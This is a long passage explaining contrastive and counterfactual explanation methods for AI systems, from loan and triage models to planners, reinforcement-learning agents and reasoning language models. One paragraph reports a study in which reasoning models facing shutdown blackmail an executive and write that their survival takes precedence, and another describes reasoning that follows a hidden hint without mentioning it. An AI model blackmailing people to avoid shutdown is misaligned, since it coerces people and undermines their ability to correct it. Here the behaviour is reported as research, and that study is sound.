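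A contradiction is also an imprecise foil, because one reply can contradict another in many ways. If the triage model wrote its advice in sentences, it would be better to score whether the new reply recommends an urgent appointment.

CELL has another problem when the model picks its words at random, because the reply might have changed without any edit. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) deal with this in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* by running each version of a prompt several times. They had GPT-2 write 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The stories were negative on average, but some were cheerful. Without the word "horrible", the average became positive, though many stories were still grim. Whether this counts as a successful change depends on whether the user cares about the average story or the worst ones.

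Their algorithm masks the prompt one word at a time and lists the words whose masking brings the score below a threshold. It then masks combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest combinations. In the tests on political leaning, a model wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier judged whether each leaned right. An explanation was a set of words that, when masked, led the classifier to judge fewer than five of ten articles right-leaning.

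Ten articles are too few to test a borderline headline. Suppose a headline produces right-leaning articles 60 per cent of the time, and masking a word makes no difference. The number of right-leaning articles would still fall below five about 17 per cent of the time by chance. If the headline has ten such words, the chance that at least one looks like an explanation is 84 per cent. Anyone using this method should rerun the chosen edit with new samples before trusting it.

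### Exact answers for small models

None of these text searches can guarantee that it has found the smallest edit. Logic-based methods can, if the model is simple enough to write out as rules. In these methods, a "contrastive explanation" is a minimal set of features to change, which is the logical sense that Geibinger and colleagues describe. For the loan, income alone is such a set, and so are the late payments. The two together are not, because changing either one is enough to change the decision. The definition therefore excludes the third change in the loan table, although it is the smallest by one of the distance measures.

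A *sufficient reason* is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. An income of 40 doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the lender would approve someone with that income and no late payments. Two late payments don't guarantee one either, because the lender would approve someone with a high enough income. The sufficient reason is both facts together. In general, each sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, so a complete list of one kind determines the complete list of the other.

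Geibinger and colleagues' versions minimise the total length of the explanation and require it to state what the fact and foil have in common. They proved that several of these problems belong to a complexity class believed to be harder than NP, so exact answers are realistic for small sets of rules but not for large neural networks. There is also more than one exact definition of a counterfactual explanation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) identifies three previously unrecognised types.

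REASONX (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) is a more practical tool, built for decision trees. Each path through a tree is a list of conditions, such as "income is at least 50". The user adds conditions, and the program discards the paths that conflict with them and finds the closest input on those that remain. The lender's rule is a tree with a single condition. An applicant who cannot undo past late payments could fix their number at two, and the program would then show that any income of 54 or more is enough.

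Users can also leave parts of the input unspecified. In one example, a decision tree predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room's temperature and the heat added by a heater. If the room is at −10 °C and the user does not specify the added heat, the answer is that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees.

REASONX can explain a neural network only through a decision tree trained to imitate it. Its answers are exact for the tree but hold for the network only where the two agree.

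### When a successful change misleads

Many counterfactual searches produce inputs that could not exist. A search that allowed fractional values would reduce the applicant's two late payments to 0.83. Wachter and colleagues' search gave some students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, and one a grade average of 8.4. On images, the same mathematics produces *adversarial examples*, in which changes too small for people to see alter the label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models on clinical questions, notes that an explanation may be clinically useless if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible edit.

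One remedy is to restrict the search, such as by allowing only 0 or 1 for race, penalising images that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly, or using an editor that produces fluent text. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead trains the model itself so that its counterfactuals are plausible, which helps with future models but doesn't explain an existing model's decisions. Restrictions can also hide faults. If a meaningless change to a letter makes the triage model answer "urgent", the hospital should know, even though that change is a poor explanation to give a doctor.

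A second difficulty is that several small changes would usually each have led to the alternative, and they suggest different reasons for the decision. The loan applicant could be told that the problem was income, late payments or a bit of both. When Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with people who had edited 76 film reviews, the edits were of similar size, but MiCE changed only 30 per cent of the words that the people had changed. Goethals and colleagues' algorithm, which stopped after five explanations, found between two and five per prompt on average.

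Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, and found them by starting the search from different random points. This is good advice, because an organisation that shows only one can pick the least embarrassing. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision, without mentioning that a different race would have changed it too. Someone commissioning explanations should ask how the supplier measures distance and how many other changes the search found.

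A change can also alter the model's output without altering the facts that the output is supposed to reflect. Swapping 7/10 for 4/10 doesn't make a reviewer dislike a film, and deleting "when convenient" from the letter doesn't change the condition of the patient's joints. Such changes are some of the most useful explanations for someone checking the model for errors, because they show it relying on the wrong thing, but they are bad advice for someone who wants a better outcome.

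Even sensible-looking advice can fail, because most searches treat the features as independent. If the lender also counted years in the current job, an applicant who moved to a better-paid job would lose those years and might still be refused. Wachter and colleagues defended assuming independence when people are checking their records for errors, since an error in one entry needn't affect the others. Advice about what to do next requires knowledge of causes, or at least conditions like those in REASONX. Goethals and colleagues add that researchers sometimes confuse which part of the input caused an output with what to do about it.

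Finally, a change that works today may fail after the lender retrains its model. Suppose retraining lowers every score by 0.1. The two changes in the loan table that only just reached 0 would fail, but clearing both late payments would still succeed with a score of 0.4. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes this as a general problem, because the smallest successful change often lies next to the boundary between two decisions.

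Researchers have responded by looking for input changes that cross the decision boundary by a wider margin. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) generates changes that lead to the alternative, on average, across a collection of plausible models. But *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compared six such methods under eight kinds of model change and found that their ranking depended on the kind. Guarantees for small adjustments to a model's parameters helped little when the model was retrained. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) reports that even robust explanations stop working as a model keeps learning from new data, and proposes repairing them after each update.

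How much it matters that an explanation still holds after the model is retrained depends on its purpose. If the department promises an applicant that a particular change will lead to a different decision, that promise must hold after retraining. A reviewer who wants to know why the model labelled a letter "routine" this morning needs an explanation of the version that was running then, and the department should keep a copy of that version.

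### What a successful change proves

Counterfactual explanations are unusually easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can run the changed input and see whether it produces the alternative answer. Methods such as MiCE run this check before they return an edit, so their flip rate measures how often they find an edit that works, not how good those edits are.

The test shows that the change was enough to produce the foil, but that alone doesn't explain why the original input led to the original output. Suppose an edit adds a sentence to the rheumatology letter saying that the patient has a high fever and one hot, swollen knee, and the model answers "urgent". That sentence might have led to "urgent" in almost any letter, so the result reveals very little about why the model answered "routine" for this one.

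Geibinger and colleagues give an example with two rules for identifying seabirds. A bird is a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It is a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird being classified is large and white, with webbed feet and a pouch. The smallest change that makes it a seagull is to remove the pouch and shrink the bird. But it would have been labelled a pelican at any size. Size appears in the explanation only because the rules require a seagull to be small.

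An edit may also contain changes that had no effect. MiCE changes about a sixth of a typical film review, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller part of an edit might have been enough. Undoing the changes one at a time can test this. If the model still outputs the foil without one of them, that change was unnecessary.

To find out what produced the original output, the reviewer can run the opposite test and remove as much of the input as possible without changing the output. The part that remains, which is the pouch in the pelican example, is called a pertinent positive, or a sufficient reason if the output would stay the same whatever replaced the missing parts.

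## Imposing the alternative and comparing what follows

A counterfactual search changes the input until the system chooses the foil. Another method keeps the input the same and forces the system to choose the foil and continue from there. The explanation then reports how the two courses differ in cost, risk or outcome.

Imposing the alternative suits systems that act over many steps. A reviewer would learn nothing from forcing the triage model to output "urgent", because the model does nothing after it gives the label. But forcing a robot to take a different first step may change everything it does afterwards.

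### Making a planner try the other option

A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions about them. All but 11 were "why" questions, and about 90 per cent of the total asked why the plan contained one choice rather than another.

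The method turns the foil into a constraint, such as "Tom must load pallet 2", and adds it to the planning problem. The same planner then solves the new problem, and the user compares the two plans. The user can accept the original plan, adopt the new one, or add another constraint and try again.

In their example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move pallet 1 to shelf 6 and pallet 2 from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must prepare each shelf before either robot can unload there, and only one robot can be at a shelf at a time. Plans that take less time are better. In the original plan Jerry carries both pallets, and the user asks why Tom doesn't load pallet 2, since Tom passes it early on.

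| | Original plan | Plan in which Tom must load pallet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | Prepares shelves 6 and 1, then moves out of the way | Prepares shelves 6 and 1, goes back for pallet 2 and delivers it at 20.5 |
| Jerry | Delivers pallet 1 at 12.5 and pallet 2 at 20.0 | Waits from 8.0 to 19.0 for shelf 6 to be free, then delivers pallet 1 at 23.5 |
| Cost | 20.0 | 23.5 |

Using Tom would take 3.5 units longer, mostly because Jerry would have to wait. If the plan with Tom had been quicker, the user would have found a fault in the original plan.

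A forced action may also contribute nothing to the goal. When the user asked why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4, the planner produced a plan in which he prepared it but nobody used it. The rest of the plan changed little, and its cost was 23.0. Krarup and colleagues therefore devised a stricter constraint, under which the forced action must contribute to a goal. The new plan had a cost of 29.0. It satisfies the constraint by having Tom carry pallet 1 to shelf 4, put it down, pick it up again and take it on to shelf 6, which is hardly what the user had in mind.

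The comparison also depends on the quality of the planner. Many planners return the first workable plan they find, so part of the extra cost may come from a poor search. Sometimes the planner finds no plan that includes the foil. Proof that no such plan exists would be an excellent explanation, but Sarwar (2025) points out in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* that a failed search doesn't prove this. He studies systems that combine discrete choices with continuous change, for which no general procedure can always determine whether a plan exists. He therefore adds a separate analysis that tries to prove, within set bounds, that the system cannot reach the goal under the constraint.

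Sometimes the foil is not taking the action. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies this to a program that schedules nurses and incurs penalty points when it breaks a rule. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus the number of missing nurses, so having one nurse on a night shift that needs three adds 7. To explain why a nurse is working a given night, the program reports the rules that the schedule would break if she were not. The ward manager learns what harm the assignment avoids, which is more useful than a difference in total score.

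### Comparing expected consequences

In *reinforcement learning*, a system uses rewards to learn a *policy*, a rule for which action to take in each situation it may meet. A user can therefore ask about a single action or about a whole way of behaving. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) uses a small grid in which an agent must reach the far corner while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. The user asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

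The agent has learned a value for each action, which estimates the total future reward. To build the foil policy, the method adds a bonus to the actions the user named:

value under the foil policy = learned value + bonus

Suppose "up" has a value of 5 and "right" a value of 3. A bonus of 2.2 brings "right" to 5.2, so the agent goes right. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current situation. It is multiplied by e^(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance and the designer chooses σ. At a distance of σ the factor is 0.37, and by 3σ it is practically zero, so the agent returns to its learned behaviour.

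With the bonus, the agent can still depart from the user's route if that leads to more reward in the long run. Forcing it to follow the route exactly would be simpler, but the simulation would be less like how the agent would really behave.

The method then simulates both policies. Separate classifiers translate the results into terms such as "in a trap" or "next to the monster", and the explanation lists the outcomes that occur under only one policy. The simplest version always follows the most probable next step. A route with a 20 per cent risk of ending in a trap could then look safe, so anyone concerned with risk should simulate many runs and report how often each outcome occurs. The simulation also needs a model of how the world responds, and if the agent's designers learned that model from data, its errors will affect the explanation.

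In a pilot survey, 82 people chose between pairs of example explanations for this grid. They tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of single actions, perhaps because the best next move was usually obvious. They also liked plenty of information, although the method is meant to leave some out. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) similarly reports that complete explanations were often preferred to contrastive ones and never worse, at least when they were of reasonable size.

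*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have tried counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning agents only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Cutting an agent's reasons down to the difference

Some agents' choices can be explained without a simulation, because programmers wrote the reasons into the agents. A *belief-desire-intention agent* has goals (its desires), information about the world (its beliefs) and plans it has committed to (its intentions). Its program forms a tree in which each goal branches into ways of achieving it, each with conditions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shows how to shorten an explanation based on such a tree to only what separates the fact from the foil.

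His example is an agent that fetches coffee. It can use the kitchen, which is free but needs a staff card, the office of a colleague called Ann, if she is in, or a shop, which costs money. The agent picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Asked simply why it picked up its own card, it gives six reasons:

- it had the goal of getting kitchen coffee;
- its own card was available;
- some staff card was available;
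- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's; and
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the system answers that its own card was available and that it preferred that card. It omits its other four reasons because they explain why it went to the kitchen, which it would have done with either card.

The method finds the point in the tree where the paths to the fact and the foil separate. It drops the goals and conditions that lie on both paths and keeps those that affect the choice at that point. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, because it assumes that a user who found an earlier action odd would have asked about that action instead. If the user names no foil, the method works out an answer for every option that could have replaced the action and keeps any reason that appears in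 at least one answer.

These explanations have a better claim to be faithful than most, because the agent really did check those conditions. The preferences are weaker. If two options were available and the agent took one, the method infers that it preferred that one, so "it preferred its own card" may only restate the choice. Programmers can fix this by recording what makes each option better, such as its price or quality. (Winikoff also tested the shorter answers on people and found some evidence that they preferred them.)

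### Replacing a sentence of the reasoning

A language model that reasons before it answers also acts over many steps, since each sentence affects the ones after it. We can therefore replace one sentence, let the model continue, and see whether the final answer changes. The search for forking tokens does this with single tokens, but replacing whole sentences lets us explain the answer by pointing to a step in the reasoning.

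Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a model of 14 billion parameters on ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, averaging 144 sentences. Then, for each sentence:

1. They kept the text up to and including the sentence and let the model finish 100 times.
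2. They cut the text just before the sentence and let the model finish another 100 times, writing a new sentence in its place.
3. They set aside the runs in which the new sentence meant much the same as the old one.
4. They compared the final answers in the two groups.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first binary digit is a zero and doesn't count. In the thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply.

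Interrupting the model to get an immediate answer misses this, because just after that sentence the model had chosen a better method but hadn't yet done the calculation. Across the ten problems, immediate answers made calculations look most important, whereas replacing sentences gave more weight to plans and to places where the model expressed doubt and backtracked. A calculation may be essential to the answer even if the model was unlikely to do anything else at that point, because the plan had already made the calculation almost inevitable.

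Bogdan and colleagues measured the change in the answers by *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. KL divergence doesn't show which answer gained, so a contrastive explanation should use the odds between fact and foil instead. Suppose the triage model's reasoning includes a sentence about "when convenient". When the sentence is kept, 90 of 100 runs end in "routine" and 5 in "urgent". When it is replaced, the counts are 52 and 45. The logarithm of the odds of "routine" over "urgent" falls from 2.89 to 0.14, so the sentence added about 2.75 to it.

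In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a model deciding whether to interview job candidates. They measured how much the share of "yes" decisions rose or fell after each kind of sentence. Some of the most common sentences that pushed strongly towards "no" described the candidate as overqualified.

They also dealt with a flaw in the earlier method. The model may write the replaced idea again a few sentences later, and the final answer then stays the same even if the idea was essential. They therefore keep replacing the idea whenever it reappears, count the rounds this takes, and measure the effect only in runs where it does not reappear again.

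Macar and colleagues applied this method to a test in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed him, and wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest kind to remove, usually disappearing after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed him. Removing sentences in which the models planned the threat had a larger effect. A reviewer who read only the original text could easily have concluded that self-preservation was the reason for the blackmail. Macar and colleagues treat the result as suggestive, since a model's internal state may not match what it writes.

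Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. The same researchers gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and picked reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, supplied more and more of this reasoning, and let the model finish. The share of runs ending in the wrong answer usually rose gradually, because the hint had slightly biased many steps.

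The wording of the last line can also distort such experiments. If the reasoning ends with "The answer is 12", changes near the end may affect the model's answer only because they alter that line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tests for this by keeping the correct steps and changing only the stated answer to a wrong one. If the model then gives that wrong answer, it is copying the line and ignoring the steps.

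### Holding chance fixed

Resampling shows how often a change would alter the outcome, but not whether it would have done so on this occasion, because each new run also uses new random draws. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* with a model that says its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and sample again, the model thanks the user for asking. But it may do that even if we leave "blue" in place, so we can't attribute the new ending to the change of colour. When they changed the word and kept the random draws the same, the model continued that purple is the colour of lavender.

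To keep the randomness in sampling the same, we need to separate it from the model's scores. The *Gumbel-max trick* does this by adding a random number to each option's logit and choosing the option with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the trick chooses each option with exactly its softmax probability.

Suppose option A has a logit of 2.0 and option B has 1.5, and the noise is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. B wins. We can now raise A's logit and keep the noise:

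| Change to A's logit | A's total | B's total | Winner with the same noise | Chance of A with new noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.4 | B | 62% |
| +0.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | B | 67% |
| +0.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | A | 73% |

With new noise, A would win most of the time in every row, including the first, where nothing has changed. Reusing the same noise shows that a rise of 0.2 would not have changed this choice, but a rise of 0.5 would have.

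Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token, which adds almost no overhead. Reusing the initial seed isn't enough, because the altered text may reach a given position after a different number of random draws. In one test, they changed the name of a story's heroine from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve. With the randomness held fixed, the new story matched the original word for word at first, but later Maeve was reunited with a lost love, where Lyra had ended up alone. Because the randomness was the same in both versions, the change of name caused the difference.

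If nobody saved the noise, we can still infer something about it from the text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, draw noise values at random from those that would have produced the observed words. In the example above, because B was chosen, we know only that its noise exceeded A's by more than 0.5. Given that, raising A's logit by 0.2 would have changed the choice with a probability of 12 per cent, and raising it by 0.5 with a probability of 29 per cent.

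They used this to compare a model before and after an edit intended to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. About 55 per cent of the regenerated sentences put the museum in Rome, and the rest kept it in Paris. Other details also changed; in one sentence, the museum's founder became a pope and the date moved back two centuries.

The method's weakness is that Gumbel noise is only one way to sample. Suppose options A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the model picks B. If the probabilities had been 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, a model sampling with Gumbel noise would certainly have picked B again, because B's probability grew by the largest factor. But another sampler might divide the range from 0 to 1 into stretches for A, B and C, in that order, each as long as the option's probability. It would then draw a random number in that range and pick the option whose stretch contains it. B's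 stretch originally ran from 0.5 to 0.7, which falls entirely within C's new stretch, so this sampler would have switched from B to C every time, although it gives each option the same probability as the Gumbel sampler does.

Data on the model's outputs cannot settle which answer is right, because that depends on how the software draws its random numbers. A department that wants such explanations should therefore have its supplier build the Gumbel method into the system from the start. Even then, the method tends to repeat the original words. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that it always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this tendency as an adjustable control on how closely a new text follows the old one.

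### What a worse outcome doesn't prove

An imposed foil may be something the system would never have done, in which case its behaviour afterwards may be a poor guide. Macar and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences that might deter blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences they wrote or took from other reasoning texts had little effect on the final decision. When they sampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some targets blackmail stopped completely. So if a reviewer types an argument for "urgent" into the triage model's reasoning and it has no effect, the same argument might still have worked had the model produced it.

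Sampling until the foil appears takes a lot of compute, though. A foil with a probability of 0.0001 would take about 10,000 attempts on average. Even ordinary sentence replacement, with 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences, takes roughly 30 million tokens for one piece of reasoning. Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

When an agent acts on the outside world, the comparison also requires predicting how the world would have responded. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers an agent that configures a communications network for an operator. Rerunning the language model shows which commands it would have sent, but finding out how the network would have performed requires a simulation.

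Finally, the system may never have considered the foil. The warehouse planner, for example, may not have looked at any plan in which Tom carries pallet 2. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations cannot directly address how the planner reached its plan. The extra 3.5 units of time are a good reason for the user to accept the original plan, but they may not be why the planner produced it.

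One way to test a supposed reason is to remove the bad consequence and run the system again. If two robots could share a shelf, Jerry would avoid the long wait that seems to be the reason for not using Tom. But Tom would still deliver pallet 2 at 20.5 by the same route, while the original plan finishes at 20.0. A planner that minimizes finishing time would therefore still select the original plan. The wait accounts for most of the extra time in the plan that uses Tom, but it isn't why the planner rejects that plan.

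## Asking the model why it rejected the alternative, and testing its answer

The easiest way to learn why a language model rejected an alternative is to ask it. This takes one more reply and no access to the model's internal values, so a hospital can do it with any supplier's model. But a language model can write a convincing reason for almost any output, whether or not the reason is true.

The reviewer can ask the triage model to edit the letter so that its answer would have been "urgent". The reply is a counterfactual explanation, like the edits a search program finds, except that the model writes it in one attempt and nothing checks it. She can also ask what the case for "urgent" lacked. Our model replied that the letter mentions no loss of function. Both replies imply that a particular change to the letter would change the label, and she can test this by submitting the changed letter.

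She should submit it in a fresh conversation, because the earlier exchange reveals the answer she hopes for. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had models rewrite school maths problems so that the answer would become a particular new number. Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, gave the target number for its own rewritten problems 86 per cent of the time when the earlier exchange was still in its context, but never in a fresh conversation.

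A single run may also mislead her, as *From Plausible to Actionable* warns. If the triage model samples its labels, it returns "urgent" 45 per cent of the time even for the original letter. She can run both letters many times and compare how often each is labelled "urgent", or have the model always return its most likely label, as most of the experiments below did.

### Proposing a change that would have worked

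Researchers judge a model's proposed changes by their flip rate and their *minimality*, which is how close they come to the smallest change that would have worked. To see why both matter, suppose a language model made the decisions for the lender in the section on counterfactual searches. It refused an applicant with an income of 40 thousand and two late payments, but would have approved the same person with an income of 54 thousand. If the model says it would have approved an income of 500 thousand, that is true but doesn't help the applicant, who needed far less. If it says 45 thousand, it gives the applicant a specific target that would still have led to a refusal.

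A model that could predict its own decisions would answer 54 and do well on both flip rate and minimality. Without that ability, it has to propose either a large change, which reliably flips the decision but is uninformative, or a small one, which often fails to flip it. A trade-off between the two measures is therefore a sign that the model can't predict where its decisions change.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found this trade-off in all seven models they tested, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. To measure minimality, they needed to know the smallest change that would reverse a decision, which is impractical to find for ordinary text. So they used three prediction tasks with two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs each. In one, the model decided whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor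 area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They collected each model's decision on every possible input, then asked the model to propose a change that would reverse each decision.

When simply asked for a change, o3 always proposed one that worked. But its proposals overshot the smallest change that would have worked by an average of 16 per cent of the possible range on the income-prediction task, 42 per cent on house prices and 50 per cent on heart disease. Asked to make a house expensive enough, o3 proposed the largest house available in 46 per cent of cases. Across all the models and tasks, only 3 per cent of proposals matched the smallest change that would have worked.

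They then told the models to make the smallest possible change and explained how they would measure it. The average flip rate on the income task fell from 97 to 36 per cent. About 40 per cent of o3's proposals now worked, and those overshot by only 1 or 2 per cent of the range. No model found the smallest successful change more than 32 per cent of the time on any task.

Unstable decisions don't explain these failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91 per cent of its failed proposals failed under every wording. Difficulty with the arithmetic doesn't explain them either, at least for o3, which correctly picked the nearest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials.

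A simpler cause may be that the models don't try to predict their own answers. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 never did so in 30 pieces of reasoning, and wrote about the decision as if some other model had made it. Explicitly telling it to predict its own answers raised the flip rate only from 21 to 23 per cent. This isn't very surprising, since ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in a separate conversation.

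Studies that used ordinary text report very different flip rates:

| Study | Task | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Income, from age and education (any change) | 97% on average |
| Mayne and colleagues | Income, from age and education (smallest change) | 36% on average |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Income, from census descriptions | 0% to 100% |
| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | Tone of a sentence from a film review | 42% to 99% |
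| Dehghanighobadi and colleagues | School maths | 0% to 13% |
| *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* | Tone of a film review | 3% to 94% |
| *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* | Whether one statement follows from another | 21% to 95% |

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters across six datasets. The models' maths results are so low partly because the task required skills other than self-knowledge. In one problem, someone fills a box with sweets and brownies until it weighs 16 pounds. Llama 3.1 70B had to change the problem so that the answer became 25. It changed a 2 to a 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered the new problem with 26. The models had to answer without showing their working, so much of the failure may be bad arithmetic.

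*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* prompted ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families for minimal edits, yet the largest models reached flip rates of 82 to 94 per cent, far above the 36 per cent on the income task. This is probably because the study measured minimality by how much of the original text survived, rather than by how far the edit went beyond the smallest one that would have worked. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes only one word but turns a clearly negative review into a clearly positive one, so these edits may have overshot as badly as o3's largest house.

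The findings also differ on whether larger models do better. In the ten-model study, each doubling of a model's size added about 12 percentage points to the flip rate, while Mayne and colleagues saw no clear benefit from more capable models. But their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and most of the improvement in the ten-model study came below that size. On film reviews, Qwen's flip rate was 17 per cent with 1.5 billion parameters, 81 per cent with 14 billion and 94 per cent with 72 billion. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better, but in their own figures the larger model of each pair had the higher flip rate in 12 of 18 comparisons.

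Both text studies also asked the model to identify the words behind its decision before it edited them. In the ten-model study, this raised the flip rate in 11 of 20 settings and lowered it in 9, but the edits usually stayed closer to the original and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important. Asking for the important words first can therefore make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had already found that results depended so heavily on the model and dataset that users could not generally trust such explanations.

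A successful flip shows only that the change was enough to produce the foil, as with edits from a search program. Someone has to test the model's proposal anyway, so it makes sense to treat the model as an easy source of edits to try. None of these three studies tested a model released in 2026, and newer models may be better at predicting their own answers.

### Supplying what the alternative lacked

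Rastogi tested the other kind of answer with questions about films and people, each with several candidate answers and a short profile of every candidate. The model chose a candidate, then named one it had rejected and described what was missing from that candidate's profile.

One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* from six candidates. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile saying that the director died in 2010. The sentence was false, but this didn't matter because the model's stated reason was only that the information was missing. When he asked again, the model chose *The Hole in the Wall*.

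Any edit might disturb a model, so a change of answer proves little without controls. Rastogi therefore tried four edits on each question, one at a time. For this one, the results were:

| | Added to the rejected option | Added to an option the model never mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence stating the missing fact | Model switched to this option | No change |
| Irrelevant sentence of similar length | No change | No change |

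We would expect this pattern if the stated reason were true. He also repeated every question without an edit, and the models gave the same answer all 1,264 times.

Models seldom give such reasons unless asked. In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, they gave a contrastive rejection 20.8 per cent of the time without being asked and 72.5 per cent when asked. Their accuracy was about 68 per cent either way. Around 32 per cent of the specific objections were plainly wrong, because the profile contained the fact that was supposedly missing. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by rereading the input.

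In Part A of the main experiment, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose from four options per question. Part B used three other models, also with four options, and Part C used the Part A models with six. To compare two edits, Rastogi counted the questions where only one of them moved the choice to the edited option. In Part A, only the missing fact moved the choice on 25 questions, and only the irrelevant sentence moved it on 7, for an odds ratio of 3.57 (25 / 7). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the edits.

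| Comparison | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the rejected option | **3.57** | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned option | 2.83 | 3.25 | **4.40** |
| Missing fact at the rejected option against the unmentioned one | 1.89 | 0.83 | **2.04** |
| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected option against the unmentioned one | 2.11 | 1.22 | **4.00** |

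The figures in bold remained statistically significant after a correction for twelve comparisons. The 3.57 result also remained significant, without that correction, when Rastogi left out any one of the three models. But the effect was uncommon. In Part A, the missing fact and the irrelevant sentence led to different results on only 32 of about 380 usable questions.

Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect an effect at the unmentioned option in Part A. If a model really prefers films whose profiles mention the director's death, adding that fact should help any film that lacks it. On 17 questions the fact moved the choice and the irrelevant sentence did not, while on 6 the reverse happened, but this difference was not significant after the correction (p = 0.24). The same comparison was significant after the correction in Part C, though only because of one model.

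The most significant result came from adding an irrelevant sentence to an option in Part C, and did not involve the models' reasons. On 36 questions, the sentence changed the model's choice when Rastogi added it to the rejected option but not when he added it to the unmentioned one. The reverse happened on 9 questions. This may be because models tend to name their runner-up as the option they ruled out. Before any edit, the rejected option had an average probability of 0.14 and the unmentioned one 0.06, so a smaller change could make the model choose the rejected option. Rastogi could check this explanation on only one model, and the result was inconclusive.

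This is a serious problem for anyone testing a model's reason for rejecting its runner-up. Our letter's logit difference is only 0.14, so almost any added sentence might change the label. A reviewer who adds a sentence reporting a loss of function should also try an irrelevant one, such as a sentence about the patient's new address, to see whether it changes the label too.

Even with a control, a switch doesn't prove that the missing fact explains the original choice. In a question about who died later, a date of death is new evidence that might reasonably change a model's answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect in Part A was larger on the other questions. Likewise, a patient who can no longer hold a cup may need an urgent appointment, whatever led the model to call the original letter "routine". We learn more when the model does not switch. Our letter stayed "routine"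 when we added a loss of function, so the absence of that symptom can't by itself explain why the model rejected "urgent".

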